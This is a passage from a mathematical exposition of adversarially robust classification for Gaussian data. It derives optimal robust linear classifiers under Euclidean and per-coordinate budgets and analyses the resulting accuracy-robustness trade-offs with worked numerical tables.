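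With λ = 10, the variances 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.137. The likelihood rule then gives the precise feature 1.74 times the weight of the noisy one, down from 20 times. The adversary produces these variances by increasing deviations in the noisy feature by 9% and multiplying those in the precise feature by 3.7. The learner correctly fits a Gaussian to the perturbed data, in which the precise feature is much less precise than before.

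The table shows the example at several values of λ. The typical move is the root-mean-square length of the adversary's perturbations in training. The last column shows how the resulting classifier performs against the adversary of the earlier sections, who attacks the decision directly with a Euclidean budget of 0.25.

| λ | Typical move in training | Learned variances | Weight on the precise feature, with the other set to 1 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 |
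|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0 | 1, 0.01 | 20 | 98.7% | 49.9% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 1.01, 0.019 | 10.8 | 98.4% | 61.9% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1.04, 0.040 | 5.2 | 96.5% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.19, 0.137 | 1.74 | 90.8% | 79.8% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 2.62, 1.11 | 0.47 | 86.3% | 79.3% |

In this example, training against moves of typical length 0.29 raises robust accuracy by 30 points and lowers standard accuracy by 8 points. However, the procedure was not derived to maximise robust accuracy, and the classifier that does maximise it, which the next section derives, has different weights.

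### Small budgets and average budgets

Theorem 2 establishes the formula only for budgets below some unspecified ε₀. The argument for this limit works when the mean squared length of the moves is less than the smallest variance. (The definition of the adversary sets this mean square to ε², but the later bounds on λ set it to ε.) In the running example, this condition requires a typical move shorter than 0.1, so the proof does not cover the row with λ = 10.

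An earlier result fills the gap. Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation*, were interested in estimating Σ⁻¹ from few samples and did not discuss adversarial examples. They minimise the worst-case Gaussian loss over all normal distributions within a given Wasserstein distance ρ of the one fitted to the sample. The Wasserstein distance used here is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one has to move the points of one distribution to obtain the other, so it is also a budget on the average move. Their solution satisfies the same quadratic equation, and they prove that it is the unique minimiser for every ρ > 0. They also give the relation between the budget and the multiplier:

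ρ²λ² = the sum of 1/r over all directions

For λ = 10, this gives ρ = 0.285. As ρ grows, the ratio of the largest learned variance to the smallest falls steadily towards 1. In the example, it starts at 100 and falls to 8.7 at λ = 10. As the adversary gets stronger, the learned covariance therefore becomes closer to isotropic, and the classifier approaches one that classifies along μ.

Restricting the adversary to linear moves does not weaken it. When the budget applies only to the average, one multiplier sets the penalty on the squared length of every move, and the linear formula above gives the best move under that penalty. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) notes that an adversary with an average budget is strictly stronger than one with the same budget per input, because it can make all the same moves and can also move some inputs less in order to move others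 further.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the difference disappears in high dimension, because the length of a Gaussian vector with many components hardly varies. That argument requires the perturbation M(x − μ) to have many components of comparable size. In the running example with λ = 10, about nine tenths of the average squared length comes from the single precise feature, so the length of the perturbation depends mostly on how far that feature lies from its mean. The approximation should be good when the squared length is spread over many directions, but it is poor when a few directions dominate. The squared length would be spread out if we split the precise feature into a hundred weak ones, or if we added a thousand features with variance 1, each of which would contribute only a small part of the squared length but which together would contribute nearly all of it.

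### The likelihood and the decision

A more basic limitation is that the adversary has the wrong objective if we care about classification errors. It perturbs each input to make it less probable under its own class. If the input lies between the class mean and the boundary, this pushes it roughly towards the boundary. But the attack pushes inputs on the far side of the mean away from the boundary, which makes the correct answer safer. Deviations from the mean are symmetric, so the attack raises the score of the correct class for exactly half of all inputs.

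A likelihood attack does considerably less damage than an attack aimed straight against the weight vector. In the running example, the strongest likelihood attack with a typical move of 0.285 lowers the ordinary likelihood rule's accuracy from 98.7% to 74.0%. Moving every input by 0.285 straight against the weight vector lowers it to 37.5%.

The excess loss in Theorem 1 has the same limitation, because its formula does not contain μ. In the earlier problems with two features of variance 1 and correlation 0.95, the likelihood rule had 62.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 when the class means were ±(1, 0.8), and 97.0% when they were ±(1, 0), the suppressor example. The covariance is the same in both problems, so the excess loss is also the same for any given C, and equals 0.24 when C = 200. Theorem 1 measures how fragile the fitted density is, and the density can be fragile even when the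 classifier's decisions are robust.

Pope and colleagues study how adversarial attacks affect the density estimates of flows, which are deep networks that assign a probability density to every image. For GLOW, a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the negative log-likelihood of test images averages 3.4 bits per dimension. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, raises the average to two million. After adversarial training, the average is 4.7 on clean images and 5.8 under the same attack. So models that are far from Gaussian can also be vulnerable, and adversarial training helps them too, but these experiments don't involve a classifier.

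Their linear analysis also shows how much the result about the mean depends on the type of attack. If the adversary must use one perturbation for all inputs, its best choice is a shift along the direction of least variance. A model retrained on the shifted data learns a shifted mean and an unchanged covariance, so the same shift works just as well against it. The best attack on a linear classifier is also a fixed shift for each class. Theorem 2 describes the learner's response to an adversary who spreads each class out, and the learner raises the low variances because of this spreading.

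In the suppressor example, this reply does harm. When the learner trains against a typical move of 0.3, it learns variances of 2.23 along the sum of the two features and 0.26 along their difference, where the true values are 1.95 and 0.05. The weight on the difference drops from 39 times the weight on the sum to under 9 times. Standard accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, and robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 falls from 97.0% to 96.1%. Robust training therefore makes the classifier slightly less robust. The learner cuts the weight on the difference because the variance there is low, even though the class difference along this direction is well beyond the adversary's reach.

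### Robust training as a prior

Ilyas and colleagues suggest thinking of robust training as enforcing a "prior" over the features a classifier learns, rather than as a way to improve classification quantitatively. On this view, training against an ℓ2 adversary keeps the classifier from relying heavily on features whose metric differs a lot from ℓ2, and the adversary's budget sets the balance between the prior and the data.

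The formula for Σᵣ supports a good part of this. The preference for equal variances comes entirely from the adversary's norm and grows with the budget, and it also affects directions that contain no real information. At λ = 10, the floor on the learned variance acts like statistical shrinkage, reducing the weight of the previous section's useless third feature from about 100 to about 0.001.

Yue, Rychener and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators*, generalise this connection. They credit the 2018 result as the first to interpret a shrinkage estimator as protection against a worst case, and note that it assumes every distribution involved is Gaussian. Their estimators drop that assumption and minimise the worst-case squared error of the covariance matrix itself. Robustness under this loss shrinks all the variances towards zero, whereas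 under the likelihood loss it increases them all. In both cases the ratios between the variances move closer to one, and the likelihood rule depends only on these ratios. The preference for a more isotropic covariance is therefore not specific to the Gaussian loss.

The word "prior" fits less well because a Bayesian prior loses influence as data accumulate. Theorem 2 already assumes unlimited data, yet the preference stays at full strength unless the budget is reduced. The preference in Nguyen and colleagues' work is closer to a prior in the usual sense. Their budget covers sampling error, so it can shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, and the preference weakens with it.

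The other mismatch is in which features robust training discourages. Ilyas and colleagues say that the misalignment of the metrics corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features. But by their definition, a useful direction is non-robust if the budget exceeds the class mean along it, whatever the variance, while the learned covariance depends on the variance and ignores the mean. The two criteria agree in the running example, where the precise feature has both a small variance and a small mean, but not in the suppressor example, where the low-variance direction is a robust feature. The theorems support a prior against low-variance directions, which is a prior against non-robust features only in data where those directions are also the non-robust ones.

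In the Gaussian model, robust training reduces accuracy whenever it changes the direction of the weights, because the classes overlap and every other rule has a higher error rate than the likelihood rule. The theorems don't imply that robustness always reduces accuracy, though. Ilyas and colleagues also construct a data set in which many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Ordinary training on this data set produces a boundary that passes close to the data, because it uses a predictive but fragile feature, while robust training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

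## The best classifier under Euclidean perturbations

In the running example, training the Gaussian model against an adversary raised robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 from 49.9% to 79.8%. No classifier can exceed 80.1% at this budget. This limit follows from a theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues. Dan and colleagues restated the theorem with an explicit formula for the classifier that reaches the limit.

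Consider all shifts z that the budget allows, and pick the one that brings the class means ±(μ − z) closest together in Mahalanobis distance:

z = the minimiser of (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) over ‖z‖ ≤ ε

The robust optimal classifier is sign(wᵀx) with

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

and its robust accuracy is Φ(√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))). So the best classifier under attack is the likelihood rule for a harder problem, in which the adversary has already moved the means towards each other. The theorem holds for any norm. The Euclidean case has a particularly simple solution, but the proof is the same for all of them.

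### Why no classifier does better

For any allowed perturbation z, the adversary can subtract z from every input of class +1 and add z to every input of class −1. The classifier then faces two Gaussians with means ±(μ − z) and covariance Σ. The likelihood rule for these Gaussians has accuracy Φ(√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))), and no classifier, linear or not, is more accurate on them. This accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier, and the z that minimizes (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) gives the lowest limit.

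Bhagoji and colleagues derive the same limit by pairing up examples. If an input of class +1 and an input of class −1 are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint. A classifier gives that point a single label, so it gets at most one of the two right. If we can pair off a share p of the examples this way, every classifier has a robust error of at least p/2.

Finding the largest p is a problem in optimal transport, the theory of how to match one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a pair is 0 if the adversary can merge it and 1 if not. The first theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues shows that the resulting bound is exact, meaning that for almost any two distributions, some classifier has a robust error of p/2 for the largest possible p.

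The best pairing for two Gaussians comes from shifting them towards each other by z and pairing the points that land in the same place. In the running example with ε = 0.25, the shifted Gaussians overlap in 39.9% of their mass, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 19.9%.

We still need a classifier that reaches the limit. Since z is a minimiser, moving it slightly towards any other allowed shift z′ cannot bring the means closer. The rate of change of (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) in that direction is −2wᵀ(z′ − z), so wᵀz′ ≤ wᵀz for every allowed z′. In other words, z is also the worst perturbation against the classifier w, and wᵀz = ε‖w‖∗. Putting this into the formula for the robust accuracy of a linear classifier gives

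(wᵀμ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw) = wᵀ(μ − z) / √(wᵀΣw) = √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))

The last step uses Σw = μ − z. Shifting the means is therefore the adversary's best attack on this classifier, and no other classifier does better against that shift.

A proof of this kind is necessary because the usual argument for the likelihood rule picks the more probable class at each point separately. That argument fails under attack, since whether an input is safe depends on the labels the classifier gives to all the points around it. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three classes on a line. The middle class has 30% of the examples and is the most probable near zero, but the classifier gains robust accuracy by never predicting it.

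For isotropic data and a Euclidean budget, they prove without using transport that linear classifiers are optimal. Among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by ε in every direction. A curved boundary therefore exposes at least as many inputs as a flat one. They also show that on one-dimensional data, if a classifier's regions are unions of intervals wider than 2ε and its robust error is nearly optimal, it must nearly have a single threshold.

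*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) uses a version of the shifting argument, taken from earlier work, that holds for arbitrary distributions. The lowest possible robust error equals the highest ordinary error that the adversary can force by moving each example by at most ε before the classifier is chosen. Frank adds that, when the data have a density, the best robust classifier is essentially unique if, after the worst such move, the two classes are equally probable only on a set of probability zero. Two shifted Gaussians with different means meet this condition because they are equally probable only on the flat boundary between them, so the Gaussian model has essentially one best robust classifier. In other problems, several classifiers can share the highest robust accuracy but differ in standard accuracy, so choosing carefully among them can reduce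 the trade-off between the two.

Since the pairing argument works for any distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues also applied it to images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and computed the lowest robust error any classifier could have on those images under a Euclidean attack. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than this minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging beyond a budget of 1.5, although the best possible classifier would fall to chance only at a far larger budget. The computed minimum is probably somewhat too low, because a finite sample leaves out many images that would have had a close counterpart in the other class.

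### A ridge term set by the budget

Under a Euclidean budget, the worst perturbation against w is parallel to w. So z = τw for some number τ ≥ 0, and since z uses the whole budget, τ‖w‖₂ = ε. Substituting z = τw into Σw = μ − z gives Σw + τw = μ, and therefore

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ‖w‖₂ = ε

This is Fisher's rule after adding τ to the variance in every direction. Statisticians call such a term a ridge. Kumano points out that the same weights minimise

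½wᵀΣw − wᵀμ + (τ/2)‖w‖₂²

The first two terms alone give Fisher's discriminant, and the third penalizes long weight vectors. Friedman's shrinkage has the same form up to scale, with τ = γv/(1 − γ), where v is the average variance. Here the budget determines τ.

To see how, take an eigenvector of Σ along which the variance is s² and the mean is m. The weight along it is m/(s² + τ), and the adversary's shift is

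m·τ/(s² + τ)

The adversary thus removes a fraction τ/(s² + τ) of the class difference along that direction. This fraction is close to 1 when the variance s² is far below τ and close to 0 when it is far above. As τ goes from zero to infinity, each component of the shift grows steadily from 0 to m, and the shift's length grows from 0 to ‖μ‖₂. Every budget below ‖μ‖₂ therefore corresponds to exactly one τ.

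At ε = 0 there is no ridge and w is the ordinary likelihood rule. As ε approaches ‖μ‖₂, τ grows without limit, the differences between the variances stop mattering, and w turns towards μ. The table shows this change in the running example, where the noisy feature has mean 1 and variance 1, the precise feature has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, and ‖μ‖₂ is 1.02.

| Budget ε | Ridge τ | Weight on the precise feature, with the other set to 1 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the likelihood rule |
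|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 10.1 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.094 | 2.1 | 91.8% | 82.5% | 67.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.194 | 1.17 | 89.0% | 80.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 86.1% | 70.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.23 | 85.2% | 54.9% | 0.0% |

Most of the change happens at budgets below or near 0.2, the mean of the precise feature. The likelihood rule's robust accuracy is within about one percentage point of the best possible at a budget of 0.1, but 30 points below it at 0.25.

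At ε = 0.25, the weights are (0.84, 0.98) and the adversary's shift is (0.16, 0.19), which reduces the mean of the noisy feature from 1 to 0.84 and that of the precise feature from 0.2 to 0.01. The precise feature is almost useless after the attack, but the best classifier still gives it slightly more weight than the noisy one because this diverts part of the attack away from the noisy feature. If the classifier ignored the precise feature, the adversary could apply the whole perturbation to the noisy one, reducing its mean to 0.75 and robust accuracy to 77.3%.

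The likelihood rule loses 49 points of accuracy at this budget. About 19 of these are unavoidable, since the theorem implies that no classifier can exceed 80.1% here. The other 30 come from using weights that are optimal only when there is no adversary.

### Comparison with robust likelihood

The ridge adds the same τ to the variance in every direction. Robust maximum likelihood instead adds between 1/λ and 2/λ, where λ is the adversary's multiplier, and it adds more in directions with larger variance.

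This makes little difference in the running example. If the likelihood learner trains against moves of typical length 0.25, its classifier has 79.5% robust accuracy at that budget, about half a point below the best. With only two features, the learner can match the best classifier exactly by training against longer moves, of about 0.41. With three or more different variances, a single λ generally cannot reproduce all the ratios between the weights.

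The more important difference is that the ridge depends on the class means, through ‖w‖₂, while the learned covariance does not. We can see the effect in the earlier pair of problems in which both features have variance 1 and correlation 0.95. For a budget of 0.3:

- With means ±(1, 0.8), the class difference along the low-variance direction is small enough for the adversary to cancel. The best ridge is 0.53, ten times the variance in that direction, and robust accuracy is 76.4%, compared with 62.7% for the likelihood rule.
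- With means ±(1, 0), the suppressor example, the class difference in that direction is more than twice the budget. The best ridge is only 0.037, and robust accuracy is 97.1%, compared with 97.0% for the likelihood rule.

In the suppressor example, the best classifier still gives the low-variance direction 23 times the weight of the other direction. Robust likelihood training cut this ratio to under 9 and lost robust accuracy. The best classifier heavily discounts a low-variance direction only when the adversary can remove much of the class difference along it.

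### When the ordinary rule is already the best

The ridge changes the direction of w only if it changes the ratios between the components of w. Suppose the class means differ along two eigenvectors with variances s² and t². Adding τ to the variances divides the corresponding weights by 1 + τ/s² and 1 + τ/t², which are equal only if s² = t². The standard and robust rules therefore coincide exactly when all the directions in which the means differ have the same variance, that is, when μ is an eigenvector of Σ. Otherwise, the likelihood rule has lower robust accuracy than the best classifier at every budget between 0 and ‖μ‖₂.

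An isotropic covariance always meets this condition, but an anisotropic one can also meet it. Dobriban and colleagues prove this for the case where μ lies in the span of the eigenvectors with the lowest variance. The best robust rule then classifies along μ, after shrinking the mean by the factor 1 − ε/‖μ‖₂. The ridge formula shows that when the classes are equally frequent, μ can be any eigenvector of the covariance.

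The lowest-variance case tests the claim that vulnerability comes from a misalignment between two metrics. Suppose we keep the covariance of the running example but let the classes differ only in the precise feature, so μ = (0, 0.2). The likelihood rule uses that feature alone and has 97.7% standard accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 84.1% at a budget of 0.1 and 54.0% at 0.19. The covariance is as anisotropic as before and the classifier is just as easy to fool, but the weight vector points exactly along μ and no other classifier is more robust. The classes are close together in Euclidean distance and look well separated only because the data vary so little in that direction.

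A classifier can therefore be vulnerable even when its weights are aligned with μ. Misalignment causes only the loss that a different classifier could avoid, and in this case none of the loss is avoidable.

All of this assumes that the two classes are equally frequent. If they are not, the weights in the theorem stay the same and only the threshold changes, as Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, show. The best classifier predicts class +1 when

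wᵀx > ½ log((1 − π)/π)

where π is the frequency of class +1. The right-hand side does not depend on the budget. When an attack shortens w, the boundary therefore moves away from the origin and towards the rarer class, even if w keeps its direction.

Dobriban and colleagues plot an example with means ±1, variance 1 and a budget of 0.5, in which class +1 has only 20% of the examples. The best threshold on x moves from 0.69 to 1.39, beyond the rarer class's own mean. Standard accuracy falls from 88.8% to 86.3%, while robust accuracy rises from 79.2% to 81.4%. So a trade-off between the two can arise from class frequencies alone, with no anisotropy. (Their general-covariance theorem prints the square root of the lowest variance in the threshold, where the variance itself belongs. The slip has no effect when the classes are equally frequent.)

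### Learning the classifier from examples

So far μ and Σ have been known. To measure how hard the problem is when a learner has to estimate them, Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as the Mahalanobis distance between the class means after the adversary's shift:

r = 2√((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z))

The best robust accuracy is Φ(r/2). Without an adversary, r is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio. In the running example, a budget of 0.25 lowers r from 4.47 to 1.69.

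Their estimator follows the theorem. It computes the mean μ̂ of yx and the sample covariance Σ̂ from n training examples. It then finds the allowed shift ẑ that brings the estimated means closest together, and uses the weights Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ). Finding ẑ is a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently.

The cost of estimation is the excess risk, the amount by which the learned classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible. For d features, Dan and colleagues prove that it is at most of order

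e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n

with high probability when n is large. They also prove that no learning method can guarantee an excess risk below the order of e^(−r²/8)·(1/r)·d/n, up to smaller corrections in the exponent, on all problems with the same r. The proof uses the shift of the means again: a robust problem is at least as hard to learn as the ordinary problem with means ±(μ − z). The two bounds differ by a factor of r², which disappears if the learner knows Σ.

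The excess risk shrinks in proportion to d/n with or without an adversary, so the budget affects it mainly through the exponential factor. In the running example, going from no attack to a budget of 0.25 multiplies that factor by about 8.5, so the learner needs roughly 8.5 times as many examples for the same excess risk, ignoring the factors of r. The lowest possible error grows even more, from 1.3% to 19.9%, so for a given number of examples the excess risk does not grow relative to that error.

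For isotropic data with variance 1 and a Euclidean budget ε, the factor is exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, the factor is about 1.3 at a budget of 0.1 and about 12 at a budget of 1. When ‖μ‖₂ is at least of order √d, a large enough budget makes the factor exponential in the number of features d.

Schmidt and colleagues used a simpler rule, sign(μ̂ᵀx), to show how many examples suffice in their low-noise setting. With more data, that rule approaches the standard classifier for isotropic data, which is not always the robust classifier under an ℓ∞ budget. Dan and colleagues ran simulations with 50 features, a budget of 0.1 per coordinate and up to 12,800 examples. The simpler rule's excess risk levelled off above zero, while their estimator's kept falling.

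Under a Euclidean budget, the ridge also protects the estimate from the useless low-variance feature discussed earlier. A ridge of 0.194 typically reduces that feature's weight from about 100 to about 0.0005.

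## The best classifier under per-coordinate perturbations

Under an ℓ∞ budget, too, the best classifier is the likelihood rule for class means that the adversary has shifted towards each other. Bhagoji and colleagues work out this shift for Σ = I, and the same solution holds for any diagonal Σ, that is, whenever the features are uncorrelated. With sᵢ² for the variance of feature i, the adversary has to minimise

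Σᵢ (μᵢ − zᵢ)²/sᵢ² over all shifts with |zᵢ| ≤ ε

Each term involves only one feature, so the adversary can treat the features separately. If |μᵢ| is larger than ε, the best shift moves that mean towards zero by the full ε. If |μᵢ| is smaller, the best shift takes the mean exactly to zero and stops there, because going further would make the classes differ again, in the opposite direction. The best weights are therefore

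wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0) / sᵢ²

and the robust accuracy is Φ(√(Σᵢ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)²/sᵢ²)).

Statisticians call this operation on the means soft-thresholding. The classifier drops every feature whose mean is within the perturbation budget, so its gradient with respect to those features is zero. The other features keep their full 1/variance weighting.

The table shows the result in the running example, with means (1, 0.2) and variances (1, 0.01).

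| Budget ε per feature | Weights (noisy, precise) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the likelihood rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 10) | 98.4% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| 0.15 | (0.85, 5) | 97.0% | 83.8% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0) | 84.1% | 78.8% | 64.0% |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0) | 84.1% | 77.3% | 45.5% |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.7% |

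At a budget of 0.1, the best ℓ∞ classifier gives the precise feature 11.1 times the weight of the noisy one, close to the ratio of 10.1 for a Euclidean budget of the same size. At 0.25, the ℓ∞ classifier doesn't use the precise feature, while the Euclidean one still gives it slightly more weight than the noisy feature.

The ridge multiplies the ordinary weight on a direction by s²/(s² + τ), which depends on the variance, while soft-thresholding multiplies it by 1 − ε/|μᵢ|, which depends on the mean but not the variance. The best classifier under an ℓ∞ attack therefore doesn't discount a feature for having low variance. If the precise feature had mean 0.3 and variance 0.0001, the best classifier at a budget of 0.25 would give it 667 times the weight of the noisy one and would have a robust accuracy of almost 100%.

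The ridge never removes an informative direction completely, because even a little weight there diverts part of a Euclidean attack from the other directions. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by the full ε, so putting weight on one feature does not weaken the attack on the others. A unit of weight on feature i raises the average score by |μᵢ| but lets the adversary lower the score by a further ε. If |μᵢ| is below ε, the weight therefore reduces the average score under attack, and it adds noise as well. Replacing the penalty (τ/2)‖w‖₂² with ε‖w‖₁ in Kumano's objective for the ridge gives the best ℓ∞ weights, even when features are correlated. The lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero, uses the same ℓ1 penalty.

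Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Classification based on GLRT*, note that for isotropic data the ordinary rule errs at least half the time once ε exceeds ‖μ‖₂²/‖μ‖₁. This ratio is an average of the |μᵢ|, with each feature counted in proportion to its weight in the rule. The limit is the same kind of average for any diagonal Σ. In the running example, averaging 1 and 0.2 with weights 1 and 20 gives the limit of 0.238 found earlier. The best classifier stays above chance until ε reaches the largest mean, which is 1.

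### The choice of coordinates

The perturbations allowed by an ℓ∞ budget form a cube, which, unlike a Euclidean ball, changes under most rotations. The best robust accuracy therefore depends on which quantities we choose as features.

To see this, we again split the precise feature into a hundred weak ones, each with mean 0.02, which amounts to rotating the axes. Before the split, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.025 does little harm, and the best robust accuracy is 97.7%. After the split, the same budget exceeds all hundred means, so the best classifier uses only the noisy feature and has a robust accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 49.6% for the likelihood rule.

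The two earlier problems from Dan and colleagues, which are equally easy without an adversary, are an extreme example of the same effect. At a budget of 6/√d, no classifier can beat chance on the problem whose class difference is spread evenly over all d features, while the problem with a single useful feature hardly changes. With 10,000 features, soft-thresholding lowers that feature's mean from 6 to 5.94, and the error rate is about one in a billion.

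Since the noise is isotropic, rotating the axes turns one problem into the other, so the two would be equally hard against a Euclidean adversary. The best robust accuracy on the spread-out problem is Φ(6 − ε√d). This is 50% here only because the budget ε exactly matches the size of the mean in each coordinate. At half that budget, it would be 99.9%.

The lack of rotational symmetry also makes proofs harder. Dobriban and colleagues reduce the isotropic Euclidean problem to one dimension by rotating it. For ℓ∞ budgets, their proof that soft-thresholding is best covers only linear classifiers, unless the classes differ in a single feature, in which case it covers all classifiers. The argument from shifted means applies to every classifier without needing a rotation. Dobriban and colleagues also consider a third class centred at the origin, halfway between the other two. Among rules that divide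 the space into parallel slabs, the best then either never predicts the middle class or subtracts 2ε from each mean instead of ε, because neighbouring classes are only half as far apart.

### Correlated features

When Σ is not diagonal, (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) contains products of different features' shifts, so the adversary can no longer choose each shift separately. For a Euclidean budget, we could remove these products by switching to the eigenvectors of Σ. Here, that would tilt the cube, and each constraint could then involve several coordinates. The problem is a quadratic program, the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints. It has no general closed formula, but standard software solves it quickly.

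Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that wherever the best classifier gives a feature a non-zero weight wᵢ, the adversary shifts that feature by the full budget, in the direction given by the sign of wᵢ. This sign can differ from the sign of μᵢ, and when it does, soft-thresholding the means does not give the best classifier.

In the earlier problem with means ±(1, 0.8), unit variances and correlation 0.95, the likelihood rule gives the second feature a negative weight. An attack on class +1 therefore raises that feature, so its effective mean becomes 0.8 + ε rather than 0.8 − ε. In the solution to the program, the negative weight shrinks to zero as the budget ε rises to 0.077. Above that, the best classifier uses only the first feature, even though the second feature's mean is about ten times that threshold.

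At a budget of 0.1, this classifier has a robust accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 77.3% for the likelihood rule. Soft-thresholding the means and then multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives 76.4%, which is worse than leaving the means unadjusted.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues plot the standard accuracy lost by the best robust classifier against the perturbation budget, for four correlated features with means 1, 2, 3 and 3.4. The curve has three kinks, which they leave for later work. Solving their example shows that each kink occurs where another weight reaches zero, at budgets of 0.23, 2 and 2.8. The weight on the feature with mean 1 reaches zero first, at a budget less than a quarter of that mean. This is the only feature with a negative weight in the likelihood rule.

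### When robustness costs no accuracy

For equally frequent classes, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also give the exact condition under which the standard and robust rules coincide. There must be a number c, at least as large as ε, such that

- every feature the likelihood rule uses has a mean of size c, with the same sign as its weight;
- every feature it does not use has a mean of size at most c.

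With uncorrelated features, the condition is that all the non-zero means have the same magnitude, whatever the variances. Under a Euclidean budget, the variances had to be equal in the directions where the classes differed, and the means could be anything.

So anisotropy alone does not create a trade-off under an ℓ∞ attack. If both features in the running example had mean 0.2, the likelihood rule would give the precise one 100 times the weight of the noisy one, yet no classifier would be more robust at any budget. Isotropic data with unequal means always produce a trade-off.

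Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues find that the same condition applies to any distribution, not just Gaussians, if the classifier minimises the linear loss −y·wᵀx and its weight vector has bounded Euclidean length. They consider such symmetry between the means too strong to occur in practice, so they expect some trade-off in almost all cases.

### How much accuracy robustness costs

Their next theorem limits the size of this trade-off. Write w = Σ⁻¹μ for the likelihood rule's weights, v for the vector of their signs, and M = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ), so that the rule's standard accuracy is Φ(M). Then the best robust classifier loses at most

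Φ(M) − Φ(M − 2Cε²/M), where C = vᵀΣ⁻¹v − ‖w‖₁²/M²

For small budgets, this bound grows as ε². When the features are uncorrelated and the budget is below every mean, they also prove a lower bound of the same order. From this they conclude that robust classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy are possible in theory when ε is small enough, and that the loss may be negligible in many applications.

In the running example, C is 12.8. At a budget of 0.1, the theorem guarantees a loss between 0.06 and 0.43 percentage points, and the true loss is a negligible 0.29 points. The loss is 1.8 points at a budget of 0.15, climbs steeply as the budget approaches the mean of the precise feature, and stays at 14.6 points from 0.2 onwards.

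The larger losses do not contradict the theorem, because it applies only when ε is at most M²/(2‖w‖₁), which is 0.119 here. This limit is exactly half the ε that reduces the likelihood rule to chance. Up to the limit, the likelihood rule has a robust accuracy of at least Φ(M/2), or 86.8% in the example, so the theorem guarantees a small loss only for attacks that the likelihood rule already withstands fairly well. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues lost all its accuracy under attack, and a Gaussian problem in which the likelihood rule did the same would be far outside the theorem's range.

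What counts as "suitably small" also depends on how many features share the signal. When the precise feature is split into a hundred, the range ends at 0.012, and the loss is 14.6 points for budgets of 0.02 and above.

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also observe that the loss vanishes exponentially fast as the standard accuracy approaches 100%. This again holds only within the range. If we reduce the variance of the precise feature to 0.0001, the likelihood rule becomes almost perfectly accurate. But with a budget of 0.25, the best robust classifier must still rely on the noisy feature, and the loss rises to 15.9 points.

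### Unequal class frequencies

Ordinary classification is hardest when the two classes are equally frequent, since knowing that one class is rarer helps with the guess. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that this can reverse for the best robust classifier. Beyond a certain perturbation budget, its standard error has a local minimum at equal frequencies, rises as the frequencies become unequal in either direction, and then falls again. The reversal happens when μᵀw is greater than 2wᵀΣw, where w now stands for the robust weights.

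In the running example this requires a budget above 0.5. Take 0.8, where only the noisy feature is left:

| Share of class +1 | Threshold on the noisy feature | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 40% | 1.0 | 21.5% |
| 30% | 2.1 | 26.1% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 19.9% |

The threshold moves towards the rarer class as the budget ε grows, as it does under a Euclidean attack. Here the threshold is log((1 − π)/π)/(2(1 − ε)), where π is the share of class +1. When π is 30%, the threshold is so far above the class's mean of 1 that the classifier misses 87% of the class. As the class becomes rarer, missing nearly all of it adds less to the overall error.

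The reversal requires a rather strong attack. If the features are uncorrelated and their means all have the same magnitude, it starts once the attack budget exceeds half that magnitude. The accuracy lost relative to the likelihood rule shows the same reversal, and in this case it does so at every budget.

### Changing a few features without limit

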